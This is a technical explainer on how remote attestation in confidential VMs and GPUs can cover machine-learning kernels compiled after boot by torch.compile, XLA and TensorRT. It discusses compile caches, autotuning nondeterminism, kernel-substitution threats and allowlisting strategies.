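# Allowlisting compiled machine-learning graphs and GPU kernels: torch.compile, XLA and TensorRT

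## What remote attestation measures, and why compiled kernels fall outside it

In remote attestation, a computer sends a remote party, called the verifier, hardware-signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The verifier compares the measurements in that evidence with an allowlist of measurements it has already decided to accept. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a piece of software. Changing even one byte of the software changes the hash. Cloud customers rely on attestation when they send private data or their own models to a machine whose owner they would rather not have to trust.

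Allowlisting suits software that developers build once and ship unchanged, because the file's hash stays the same. But compilers such as torch.compile (part of the PyTorch framework), XLA (from Google) and NVIDIA's TensorRT translate machine-learning models into GPU code, often on the machine that will run it and often after that machine has finished its boot measurements. Whether a verifier can approve code that did not exist at boot depends on what its policy accepts.

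### Measured boot and the signed report

The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. An attester produces evidence about itself, and a verifier appraises the evidence against reference values, which are the entries of the allowlist. Their main example is a machine that boots in layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating-system kernel before starting that. A malicious bootloader gains nothing by lying about itself, since the layer below has already recorded its hash. The chain could go one step further, they note, with the operating-system kernel measuring an application. (The word "kernel" has two meanings in this field. Here "operating-system kernel" always appears in full, and a plain "kernel" is a compiled function that runs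 on the GPU.)

A confidential virtual machine applies the same idea inside a rented server. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the host, so the cloud company's system software cannot read it. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX. Intel's 2025 specification of the module that manages these machines describes a launch measurement that accumulates while the host builds the virtual machine. The module adds the address of each initial memory page to a running SHA-384 hash, along with the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. Nothing can be added to this hash after the build ends. Four other registers start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine can add to them as it runs.

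When the virtual machine requests a report, the CPU gathers the launch measurement and the four registers and authenticates them with a key that only the CPU can use. A separate component with an Intel-certified key checks this report and signs it, producing a "quote" that a remote verifier can check. The verifier confirms the signature, then compares the hashes with its reference values. In practice, most of the information it receives concerns booting. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists bootloader activity, hardware and firmware configuration, and other events logged at boot.

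### What the GPU's own report covers

The CPU's quote does not cover the GPU's internal state, so NVIDIA's confidential GPUs produce a separate report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure on an H100 by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The GPU signs the report with a key that chains back to a secret fused into the silicon at manufacture. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware. The verifier uses those versions to fetch the matching manifests of reference values from an NVIDIA service, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, and compares each record with its reference value. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

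NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verifier can learn from GPU attestation. The current version has 31 claims per GPU, none of which concerns the kernels that an application loads. Many state whether certificates are valid, a manifest's signature is valid, or its version matches. Others state whether secure boot is on, debugging is off, the report is fresh, or the measurements agree with the manifests.

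The "driver" item in that list does not include the driver's operating-system module. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU's attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of that module. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU's side of the attestation has to cover it, for instance through dm-verity, a Linux mechanism that checks a read-only disk against one known hash.

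The virtual machine encrypts each kernel before it goes to the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, a copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted kernel from a shared buffer and decrypts it into protected memory, with an integrity check. This protects against a host that tampers with the connection, but not against a kernel that was already wrong when the virtual machine encrypted it. Gu and colleagues also traced six kinds of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU. The CUDA path, which applications use, is the only one whose security they had to mark as unknown, because NVIDIA keeps the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver closed-source.

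### From Python source to GPU memory

A layer of a neural network might be written in Python as `relu(x @ W + b)`. The compiler first turns this into an operator graph, in which tensors pass between a matrix multiplication, an addition and a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). If the operators ran separately, each would write its result to memory for the next to read back. To avoid this, the compiler usually fuses operators, for example by merging the addition and the ReLU into the same kernel as the multiplication. It then writes the fused version in an intermediate code and translates that into machine instructions for one type of GPU.

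| Stage | When it comes into being | In the launch measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Python source and the compiler's own files | Before boot | Yes, if the measured boot chain extends to the disk image that holds them |
| Operator graph | When the model first runs, or in an earlier export step | No, unless somebody exported it into the image |
| Intermediate code | During compilation | No |
| Kernel | During compilation, or read from a stored file | No, unless the file was in the image |
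| Kernel in GPU memory | Shortly before its first use | No |

For a model that compiles on first use, launch measurement therefore ends between the first row and the second. Neither Intel nor NVIDIA states this boundary for machine-learning compilers. It is an inference from the order of events, but a fairly safe one, because a hash completed before the compiler started cannot depend on what the compiler wrote.

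Autotuning complicates the obvious remedy of compiling in advance, hashing the kernels once and putting those hashes on the allowlist. A GPU multiplies matrices tile by tile, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, so compilers time several candidate kernels on the actual GPU and keep the fastest. Because timings are noisy, either of two almost equally fast candidates may win, and the compiled bytes change with the winner. A compiler that chooses kernels this way can't guarantee a reproducible build, in which the same inputs always give byte-identical output.

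Confidential mode probably makes this worse. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that CUDA's event timers can return negative durations on B200 GPUs running in this mode with TDX. NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers to close timing side channels. Asad and Grunseid conclude that an autotuner's choices cannot be trusted in confidential mode.

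Compilation is also slow, so frameworks store compiled output in a compile cache to avoid compiling the same model again (PyTorch has several such caches). They look up entries by cache key, which is a hash of the compilation's inputs, such as the graph, the compiler version and the GPU type. A cache key is easy to confuse with a content hash, which is a hash of the compiled output itself. If somebody replaces a stored file, its content hash changes but its cache key doesn't, so the framework loads the replacement unless another check stops it.

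### Why two correct kernels can disagree

A verifier might hope to ignore the bytes and test what a kernel computes. Floating-point arithmetic makes that harder than it sounds, because the result of a sum depends on how one groups the terms. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers just above 2048 are two apart: 2048, 2050, 2052. Adding 1 to 2048 gives 2049, which has no representation and rounds back to 2048. Hence

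$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

With 32-bit numbers the same thing happens from 16,777,216 upwards.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of perhaps thousands of terms, which the GPU adds in groups, in parallel. A different tile size can change the groups, so two correct kernels for the same operator can differ in the last digits of their results. A test that requires identical outputs would therefore reject a good kernel. A test with some tolerance accepts both, but it also accepts any malicious kernel whose changes stay within the tolerance on the inputs tested.

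### Recording files that appear after boot

The four open registers of a TDX machine offer a way to record late files. Software hashes the file and "extends" a register with the result:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{file}))$$

Here $H$ is SHA-384 and the bars mean concatenation. Software in the virtual machine can only extend a register, not set it to a chosen value. The Linux kernel (2025) has exposed these registers as files since version 6.16, and a program extends a register by writing exactly 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 hash, to its file.

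The register's final value depends on both the content and the order of the files. Recording file *a* and then file *b* leaves the register at $H(H(0 \,\|\, H(a)) \,\|\, H(b))$, and the reverse order gives an unrelated value. Compilers often build kernels in parallel, so twelve kernels that finish in no fixed order could leave the register at any of 12!, or 479,001,600, values, which is too many to allowlist practically. Instead, the machine can keep a log of the individual hashes. The verifier replays the log, checks that it ends at the value in the signed quote, and then judges each entry separately. The log needs no protection of its own, because replaying an altered log would give the wrong value.

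This gives the verifier an authentic hash of every compiled file that the machine recorded. The verifier still needs a reason to accept each hash, and Android and Apple's Private Cloud Compute each have their own rule about which generated code may run. Compromised software cannot erase an earlier entry, but it can load a file without recording it. The component that hashes files before loading them must therefore be in a layer that the verifier has already checked.

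In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, though it uses its own signed quotes for applications. It is designed to stop an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that manages the cloud's workloads, who can open a shell inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. The system relies on a module in the guest's operating-system kernel, which the boot process measures. Once the virtual machine and the GPU have passed attestation, a policy service, itself running in protected hardware, issues the module a signing key. The module then hashes the running application and signs the hash, and the service releases decryption keys only if that hash satisfies the user's policy.

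The extra step takes very little time. Attesting the virtual machine and its H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application step added about 0.015 seconds, though this figure is rough because its standard deviation was ten times as large. But the application in that test was a program that only returns zero. For their speed tests, Schambach and colleagues served a Llama model of 8 billion parameters through a TensorRT-LLM engine, a compiled file optimised for the H200, and they describe no step that hashes the engine or any kernel in it. EnclaveX is good evidence that measuring applications at run time adds little delay, but it does not show how to measure the compiled model.

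### Who could substitute the code

One of the two kinds of attacker that matter here can write to the machine's storage. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, assume an adversary who controls the host and everything else outside the virtual machine, including disks. If the compile cache is kept on such a disk so that new machines can start without compiling anything, the attacker can swap one compiled file for another. Both attestation reports still pass, because the hashes of the Python source and the compiler haven't changed and the GPU's firmware is genuine.

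The other attacker controls the software inside the virtual machine, either by exploiting a flaw in it or by running the service. A customer may want proof that the large model they paid for answered their request, since the company may prefer to use a cheaper one. Chantasantitam and colleagues write that existing attestation systems of this kind record only the initial configuration, so they miss later changes to the weights or the path of execution. Their system, EVOLVE, rewrites a program before deployment so that a monitor checks its memory writes and indirect calls. It slowed a decision-tree classifier by a factor of 1.07 and a small neural network by 2.13. EVOLVE also relies on the processor refusing to execute data pages. This doesn't protect against a substituted GPU kernel, because the CPU only handles the kernel as data to send to the GPU and never executes it.

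Chantasantitam et al. and Gu et al. both leave denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, and the same limits make sense here. The two attackers that remain in scope call for different defences. A disk with authenticated encryption, under a key that only an attested virtual machine can obtain, would stop an outsider from planting a kernel in the cache, but not someone who controls the software inside the virtual machine, because they already have the key.

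## torch.compile: separate caches of graphs and kernels

torch.compile does not put a compiled model into one file. It spreads the result over several caches, and by default it may still be adding to them while the server answers requests. A verifier therefore has to know which of these files affect what the GPU computes, and when they appear.

### From a Python function to a cubin

A developer wraps a Python function in torch.compile, and compilation starts when the function is first called. The front end, Dynamo, interprets Python bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Python translates source code. As PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) explains, Dynamo traces the function and produces an FX graph, which is PyTorch's form of the operator graph. It also produces replacement bytecode, which calls the graph and does whatever the graph can't express, such as appending to a Python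 list, and guards, the conditions under which the graph and bytecode remain valid. For `relu(x @ W + b)`, the graph has three operators, and the guards check such things as the type, device and shape of `x`.

AOTAutograd runs next. If the model is in training, it traces a joint graph of the forward pass and the backward pass (which computes gradients), then splits the graph so that the compiler can handle each half. A server that only answers requests needs just the forward pass.

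Inductor, the back end, fuses operators and writes the fused kernels in Triton, a language for GPU code with its own compiler. It also writes a Python wrapper that allocates memory and launches the kernels in order. Triton's compiler then translates each kernel through several forms. For NVIDIA GPUs, Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists two of Triton's own intermediate forms, then LLVM's intermediate form, PTX (NVIDIA's assembly language), and finally a cubin, the binary that the GPU runs.

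Some kernels take a different route. When autotuning is on, Inductor can time its Triton kernels for a matrix multiplication against those in ATen, PyTorch's built-in operator library. The announcement of PyTorch release 2.14 (PyTorch, 2026) describes another optional source of kernels to time, NVGEMM, which generates them with NVIDIA's CUTLASS tools. The ATen kernels ship with PyTorch and its libraries, so a measured disk image already covers them. The Triton and NVGEMM kernels usually don't exist until someone runs the model.

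### Code that appears while the server runs

When Dynamo reaches Python code it can't trace, it compiles the graph it has so far, lets ordinary Python run that code, and starts a new graph afterwards. PyTorch calls this a graph break. In one of its examples, a function computes `y = x ** 2 / 2`, saves `y` to disk, and then computes `z = y ** 3 / 6`. Saving to disk forces a break, so Dynamo produces two graphs with plain Python between them.

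An if-statement that depends on the contents of a tensor also causes a graph break. Dynamo compiles the code after the break only when execution reaches it, so a branch that no request has taken yet has no kernels. A rare input could therefore cause the server to compile new kernels weeks after a customer checked its attestation.

A new tensor shape can also trigger compilation. If a server has compiled `x + 1` for a 3-by-3 tensor and then receives a 4-by-4 one, the shape guard fails. Dynamo tries the guards of every version it has stored for that code and compiles another if none pass. By default, when a shape changes, it tries to compile a version that accepts varying sizes, so a server doesn't need a separate kernel for every prompt length. PyTorch's *Dynamo Isolate Recompiles for torch.compile* gives a default limit of eight compiled versions for one piece of Python code. After that,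 PyTorch runs the operators uncompiled, in what it calls eager mode. This is slower but easier to attest, since eager mode mostly uses kernels that were already on the disk.

The set of artifacts is finite, but nobody can list it at boot because it depends on which requests arrive and in what order. The machine could record each new artifact in one of its run-time registers, but a customer with an earlier attestation quote would need a new one to learn about it.

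A server can avoid this by compiling everything before it handles requests. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, works this way. According to its documentation page *torch.compile*, all compilation is guaranteed to finish before the first request, and no request triggers more. A machine running vLLM could therefore record the complete set of compiled code before issuing its first quote. This guarantee comes from vLLM's own code, not from torch.compile, so a verifier that relies on it has to measure vLLM and its configuration.

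### What the caches store

PyTorch can cache the output of the stages that take up most of the compile time. *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero* (2024) reports that in most of PyTorch's training benchmarks, Dynamo took only 5–10% of compile time, AOTAutograd took 40–45%, and Inductor, including Triton, took about 50%. Caching the output of AOTAutograd and Inductor could therefore remove over 90% of the compile time on later runs.

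Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* lists the caches, which by default are in a folder under `/tmp` named after the user. The right-hand column below is inferred from what each cache stores.

| Cache | Contents | What a substituted entry could change |
|---|---|---|
| AOTAutograd | Joint graphs | The operators themselves |
| FX graph | Compiled graphs, with wrapper code and guards | Which kernels run, in what order and on what data |
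| Triton | Cubins and the intermediate stages | What a kernel computes |
| Autotuning | Results of timing the candidates | Which candidate runs |
| Dynamic-shape profile | Decisions about which sizes may vary | Which versions the compiler builds |

Another cache bundles FX graph entries with their Triton kernels. Mega-Cache packs all of these into one portable string of bytes. A user calls `save_cache_artifacts()` after running the model, stores the result in a database, and calls `load_cache_artifacts()` on another machine to fill its caches. PyTorch can also share entries between machines through a Redis database.

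Ulgen notes that the caches check whether the PyTorch version, Triton version and GPU match those the cache was built with. This catches mistakes such as loading an old bundle after an upgrade, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can build a malicious bundle with the right versions.

### The inputs to a cache key

The source code of PyTorch 2.6, from early 2025, shows exactly what goes into the key for an FX graph:

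- the graph, with the shape, data type and other metadata of each input tensor;
- the values of constants attached to the graph, with some exceptions;
- the source of any Triton kernels that the user wrote by hand;
- compiler settings, including the precision allowed in matrix multiplication and whether deterministic algorithms are on;
- a hash of PyTorch's own source files;
- the versions of Triton and CUDA, and the name of the GPU;
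- an identifier that each custom compiler pass supplies for itself.

PyTorch serialises all of this and uses its SHA-256 hash as the key. The hash does not cover the values of tensors that enter the graph as inputs. When models pass their weights as inputs, two models with the same architecture but different weights get the same key. A verifier who cares which weights the server used has to hash them separately.

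Triton has its own key for each kernel. In Red Hat's account it is a SHA-256 hash of five items joined together:

$$K_{\text{Triton}} = H(\text{compiler} \,\|\, \text{kernel source} \,\|\, \text{GPU target} \,\|\, \text{options} \,\|\, \text{environment})$$

The compiler item covers Triton's version and its core files. The options include the number of warps, which are groups of GPU threads that run together. The last item covers only the environment variables that Triton's developers marked as affecting the output.

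Keys of this kind depend on developers remembering to include everything that affects compilation. vLLM computes another key from its own configuration, PyTorch's settings and the code of the model's forward pass. vLLM's *[torch.compile] config hashing refactor follow-ups* (2026), a GitHub issue from April, describes a move to include new settings by default, so that developers are less likely to omit one by accident. If they omitted a setting that affects compilation, two requests that differ only in that setting would share a key, and the second could receive code compiled for the first.

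Keys can also be too specific. In *Torch compile cache sharing across different GPUs*, a PyTorch forum user compiled a model on one GPU of an eight-H100 machine and sent the Mega-Cache bundle to another, but PyTorch compiled everything again. The user saw a different FX graph hash for each GPU in the logs and suspected that this was the cause. Release 2.14 extends compile-on-one-rank, an optional mode for this situation. Without it, PyTorch could write the tracing GPU's number into the graph, so identical GPUs produced different graphs.

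### One key, several possible files

The difference between a cache key and a content hash is easiest to see with a single graph. Suppose a server compiles `relu(x @ W + b)` with autotuning on, starting from empty caches. Let $K$ be the cache key and $C$ the content hash:

$$K = H(\text{request}), \qquad C = H(\text{stored bytes}).$$

On Monday candidate A is slightly faster, and the compiler stores a file with content hash $C_A$ under $K$. On Tuesday somebody clears the caches and compiles again. Candidate B is faster this time, so the compiler stores a file with hash $C_B$ under the same $K$. On Wednesday an attacker with access to the disk replaces that file with a malicious one, whose hash is $C_M$. The key is still $K$ because the request hasn't changed. A verifier with $K$ on its allowlist would accept all three files, while one with only $C_A$ would reject both the attacker's file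 and Tuesday's legitimate one.

PyTorch 2.6 does not distinguish the three at load time. It computes $K$, opens the folder with that name, and loads the files one by one until it finds one whose guards hold. It loads them with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, which can run arbitrary code during loading. A malicious file can therefore take over the process before PyTorch checks that file's guards. The remote cache has the same weakness, because PyTorch fetches an entry by key and unpickles whatever it receives.

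PyTorch computes a content hash when it saves an entry, but uses it only to give the file a unique name and never recomputes it on loading. Recomputing it would catch a corrupted file but not an attacker, who can name a malicious file after its own hash. The expected hash therefore has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as a signed allowlist.

The danger is still current, though PyTorch 2.6 is now an old release. vLLM's 2026 documentation page *Security* warns that vLLM loads cache contents "without cryptographic integrity verification, including formats that support arbitrary code execution." Anyone who can write to the cache folders may be able to crash vLLM or run their own code in it. By default one of those folders holds ahead-of-time compiled models, Inductor graphs and Triton kernels together.

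vLLM tells users to restrict who can write to the folders, to avoid mounting them from untrusted storage, and to accept caches only from a trusted build pipeline. It also recommends treating the cache with the same care as the vLLM installation. In an attested machine this has a fairly demanding consequence. If the verifier insists on a hash for every file of the installation, it should insist on one for every file in the cache too.

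### What a verifier would have to hash

Hashing only the cubins would leave a large gap. Inductor's Python wrapper determines which cubin to launch, on which tensors and in what order. Because the wrapper is ordinary Python, a malicious one could load other cubins instead of the approved ones. The verifier therefore also needs hashes of the wrapper and of the metadata file that Triton stores beside each cubin. If a package also stores Dynamo's output, the verifier needs a hash of that too, because the guards in it select which compiled version handles a given input.

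Environment variables can also change which kernel runs. With `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE=1`, Triton looks for replacement code in a separate folder before it checks the cache. Developers use this to test hand-edited kernels. An attacker who could set the variable and write to the folder could run a different kernel even though every file in the cache still matched its approved hash.

The check must run before PyTorch loads a cache entry, because unpickling the entry can execute code. A safer loader would read the file into memory, hash it, record the hash in a run-time register, compare it with the allowlist, and only then unpickle those same bytes. If it read the file from disk again, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. Like any component that records late files, the loader must be part of the measured software.

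### Forty kernels with three candidates each

How many hashes would such an allowlist need? For illustration, take a compiled model with 40 fused kernels, and suppose the autotuner finds three nearly tied candidates for each one. If the verifier hashes the whole bundle of winners, the number of possible hashes is

$$3^{40} = 12{,}157{,}665{,}459{,}056{,}928{,}801 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}.$$

At 32 bytes per hash, the list would take up about 389 exabytes. If the verifier approves each kernel separately, it needs only 40 × 3 = 120 hashes, or less than four kilobytes.

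The size of the gap depends on the invented numbers. If only ten kernels had ties, with two candidates each, there would be 1,024 possible bundles, and a verifier could list them all. The smaller figure is also a little optimistic, because it assumes that each candidate compiles to the same bytes every time and that choosing one doesn't affect the other kernels. Fusion can break the second assumption, since a matrix multiplication may absorb the addition that follows it if one candidate wins, but leave it as a separate kernel if another does.

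The more serious problem is that per-kernel approval doesn't check how a wrapper uses the kernels. A language model consists largely of layers with identical shapes, which can share the same kernels and differ only in their weights. A dishonest company could write a wrapper that skips every second layer, which would save nearly half the computation while launching only cubins on the allowlist. A wrapper could also make the model's answer wrong, even though each approved kernel works correctly, by giving a kernel the weights of the wrong layer or launching too few threads to fill the output matrix.

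Adding the wrapper's hash to the allowlist closes this gap, but if the wrapper's text includes the winning configuration of each kernel, it can vary in the same $3^{40}$ ways as the bundle. The verifier could instead treat the wrapper as a template with 40 slots, approve one hash for the template and three for each slot (121 in total), and check that every slot held one of its own candidates. This would work only if the order of the kernels and their arguments stayed the same whichever candidates won. PyTorch currently has no such check. Another option is to approve the FX graph instead of the code generated from it, which is close to what a system called TAO does.

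### Deterministic mode and ahead-of-time packages

It would be simpler if the compiler made the same choices every time, and PyTorch has a setting that comes close to ensuring this. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, turning it on also puts Inductor into a deterministic mode. Inductor then stops timing its templates for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, and uses the eager kernel instead. It stops timing configurations for reductions (operations that combine many numbers into one, such as sums) and picks one by fixed rules. It also stops testing whether padding a matrix would make a multiplication faster.

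PyTorch's developers tested whether timing noise alone can change a model's output, as described in the commit *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*. They ran a model in default mode and saved the result, then ran it again with deliberately distorted timings. The distortion changed the numerical results for two of the models they tried, BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet, but not for a third, DistillGPT2. In deterministic mode, the distortion no longer changed the results for BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet.

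But they compared numerical results, not files, and the mode is meant to keep only those results stable. It turns off the benchmarking that affects numerical results, but some choices change the machine code without changing the results. For instance, an elementwise addition gives the same answer whatever its tile size, because the tile size doesn't change how any sum is grouped. PyTorch's description of the mode does not rule out timing several versions of such a kernel and keeping the fastest. Two runs could therefore produce identical numbers but leave different cubins in the cache. The purpose of the work explains the focus on numerical results. In the announcement of release 2.10, PyTorch (2026) links its interest in determinism to reinforcement learning, not to security.

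Other developers remove timing from the autotuning of particular kernels. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.ops.determinism*, a module for one family of Triton kernels, reuses stored autotuning results if Triton is recent enough. With older versions, it estimates how much shared memory each configuration needs and picks the one that needs the least, breaking ties in favour of fewer warps. Two machines with the same list of configurations should then make the same choice, even if their timings differ. XLA also stores autotuning results, but for whole models.

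A verifier does not need a reproducible build if one trusted machine compiles the model and every server loads the resulting file. PyTorch has added several tools that suit this approach. *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026), from PyTorch, describes the newest, a function called `aot_compile` that runs the whole pipeline in advance, including autotuning, and saves the result to disk. The function is still experimental. It cannot compile functions with graph breaks, and its output raises an error at run time if tensor shapes differ from those of the example inputs, unless somebody has turned the guards off. These restrictions are inconvenient for developers but useful to a verifier, because an unexpected request produces an error instead of new code.

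Mega-Cache also lets servers share one compiled result, but it doesn't force them to use it. If a key doesn't match, as on the forum user's second H100, torch.compile compiles the model again, and the server runs code that nobody approved.

An older tool, AOTInductor, turns an exported model into a `.pt2` package that can run without Python. During packaging, it can run the model with real inputs, capture the Triton configurations the autotuner chose, and write them into the packaged source. Release 2.14 made this quicker by removing a second round of code generation.

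A third option, `torch.compiler.precompile`, returns readable Python source and a binary cache. PyTorch's *torch.compiler API reference* (2023), last updated in July 2026, describes the cache's integrity tag, which includes a hash called `code_hash`. The loader uses the tag to reject a cache that belongs to different source code. This prevents mix-ups but doesn't prove who made either part, and an attacker who can replace both could presumably write a matching tag. PyTorch warns users to treat the pair as trusted, executable input because loading it runs the source.

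With any of these packages, the allowlist needs only one content hash for each file the builder releases, even if the autotuner chose from $3^{40}$ combinations. None of the packages is guaranteed to have identical bytes when built twice. The closest guarantee is compile-on-one-rank, which makes Inductor's generated source identical across the GPUs of one job, but PyTorch does not extend this to separate builds or to the cubins. A customer can therefore confirm that a server loaded the file the builder published, but can't count on rebuilding that file from source to check that the builder was honest.

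## XLA: fixing the autotuner's choices before deployment

XLA can save its autotuner's choices for a whole model in one file, then compile the model again from that file without timing anything. A verifier could therefore approve all the compiler's inputs, including the file, and recompile the model to check the output. This check would work only if the second compilation produces exactly the same bytes.

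### From HLO to an executable

XLA compiles models from frameworks such as TensorFlow and JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing. Its form of the operator graph is called HLO, short for "high level operations". According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, frameworks pass the model to XLA in a versioned format called StableHLO, which XLA converts to HLO.

The initial HLO doesn't specify how the GPU will do the work. For `relu(x @ W + b)`, it contains little more than a matrix multiplication, an addition and a maximum with zero. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* describes the steps that follow. XLA divides the model among GPUs if there are several, simplifies the graph, and chooses each tensor's memory layout. It then decides which operators to hand to NVIDIA's libraries and which to compile with Triton, and the autotuner runs at this stage. The main fusion passes come afterwards,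 so the autotuner's choices could presumably affect what gets fused. Finally, XLA orders the steps, assigns memory to each tensor, and writes the program as a list of "thunks", each a unit of work such as a kernel launch or a library call.

The finished executable contains the compiled GPU code, the list of thunks and the memory layout. The executable suits a verifier better than torch.compile's Python wrapper, because one hash covers the generated kernels, their order and the tensors they work on. To skip every second layer, a company would have to change the list of thunks, which would change the hash. The hash doesn't cover the library kernels, so a measured disk image has to cover them. It may also not cover the last step of compilation, since OpenXLA describes the code in an NVIDIA executable as PTX, which NVIDIA's software still has to translate into machine instructions.

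Each executable works only for the exact tensor shapes and number formats it was compiled for, according to JAX's guide to slow compilation. A server that accepted prompts of any length up to 4,096 tokens could therefore need 4,096 executables, each with its own approval. JAX's advice is to pad inputs to a few fixed sizes. If the server padded every prompt to 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, six executables would be enough.

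### Which binary gets built, and what it outputs

OpenXLA's page on determinism gives two reasons why a model's results can vary on a GPU. The first is live autotuning, in which XLA times candidate kernels during compilation and picks the fastest. The candidates come from cuBLAS and cuDNN (NVIDIA's libraries for matrix and neural-network operations), from Triton, and from XLA's own code generators. Their times may differ by only microseconds, so a hot GPU, a change in clock speed or a busy operating system can change which kernel XLA picks. Two compilations of the same HLO can therefore produce different binaries.

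The second reason is that the order of additions can vary between runs of the same binary. The scatter operator adds values into chosen positions of a tensor, and several GPU threads may add to the same position in whatever order they arrive. Rounding depends on that order, so the total can change.

Only autotuning changes the hash of the code, so a verifier who checks hashes can ignore the order of the threads. Thread order does matter to someone who checks a service by repeating a request and comparing the answers, though for inference the problem may be small in practice. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* tested dozens of set-ups, and nearly all gave bit-for-bit reproducible results as long as the settings stayed fixed.

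### Saving the choices

The most direct remedy is to tune the model once and save the results to a file. TensorRT's timing cache has a similar purpose. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* shows a record from an XLA results file. The record identifies the GPU by details such as its 108 cores and 1.41 GHz clock. It also contains the HLO of one small matrix multiplication, the winning Triton configuration (32-by-32 tiles and four warps), and that configuration's running time of 31,744 nanoseconds. Because measured times vary between runs, two tuning runs would almost certainly write different files even if they chose all the same configurations. A verifier should therefore either approve one published file or compare only the chosen configurations.

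Reusing the file causes no slowdown while the GPU type and XLA version stay the same, but it doesn't carry over well to other GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test of a Triton-style autotuner on three types of GPU with the same list of candidates. The autotuner chose the same candidate on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) reports that Triton kernels using another GPU's settings lost at least 20% of their performance and, in the worst cases, ran about ten times slower. The builder therefore has to tune on each type of GPU that the service uses. It would be sensible to do this outside confidential mode, because Asad and Grunseid found that timers are unreliable there.

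According to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*, XLA uses any saved results it finds and still tunes the remaining fusions live. The user is responsible for checking that the results came from the right XLA version. The cache can be a directory, which must be writable because XLA adds results to it as it runs. A single read-only file is the better choice for an attested machine.

With the flag `--xla_gpu_require_complete_aot_autotune_results`, XLA uses only saved autotuning results and stops with a "NotFound" error if one is missing. The flag doesn't make the kernels slower, but it can make an upgrade fail. If a new version of XLA fuses the operators differently, the old file no longer has a record for every fusion, and the model won't compile until somebody tunes it again. For a verifier, this failure is better than a kernel that nobody approved.

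An attacker who could edit the file could do less than one who could replace the executable, because the file can presumably only select among kernels that XLA can already generate. But some of those kernels may be faulty. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes how Google tunes tile sizes every day for TPUs, its machine-learning chips, and compares each candidate's output with that of the compiler's default. These comparisons reveal crashes and silent numerical errors. The file therefore needs the same protection as the compiler's other inputs.

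### Doing without timing

Setting `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0` turns the benchmarks off, and XLA uses the default or first valid configuration for each kernel. The builder then has no file to publish, but some kernels may be slower than necessary.

The slowdown from turning off autotuning depends on the model. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports a test on AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure prediction model, running on NVIDIA's L4 GPU. Without autotuning, the run took 1% longer and compilation was 7% faster. But the work on three GPU types includes a matrix multiplication that a fixed tile size slowed by a factor of 29 to 70. The output matrix was 100 by 1,000 and the tiles were 128 by 128, so there were only eight tiles for more than a hundred processors on the GPU. The experimenters chose that tile size, which is not XLA's default, but any rule that ignores timings can be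 slow for some matrix shapes.

The flag `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` makes XLA reject kernels whose results can vary with thread order and rewrite operators such as scatter so that additions happen in a fixed order. The rewritten operators need extra sorting or summing steps, and OpenXLA warns that the slowdown can be substantial. If an operator has no deterministic version, compilation stops with an error. The rewriting doesn't help a verifier who only compares hashes, so the slowdown is worth accepting only if someone also intends to compare outputs.

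This flag's effect on autotuning is less clear. According to OpenXLA's determinism page, the flag stops live benchmarks. But an NVIDIA engineer proposed it in 2024 to allow autotuning while nondeterministic operators were off, as Sergachev, in *[GPU] Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops*, explained. The behaviour may have changed, or the page may be wrong, so a verifier should also insist on one of the autotuning flags.

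### Approving the inputs and recompiling

With the choices fixed, the executable should depend only on things that a builder can publish:

$$E = \text{XLA}(G, V, F, A, D)$$

Here $G$ is the unoptimized HLO, $V$ the compiler version, $F$ the flags, $A$ the autotuning file and $D$ a description of the GPU. The builder publishes all five. The verifier runs the same compiler on them, hashes the result, and compares it with the hash that the attested machine recorded before it loaded its own executable. If the two match, the verifier doesn't have to trust the machine the builder compiled on. Because $A$ specifies one winner for each kernel, it allows only one of the $3^{40}$ possible combinations for forty kernels.

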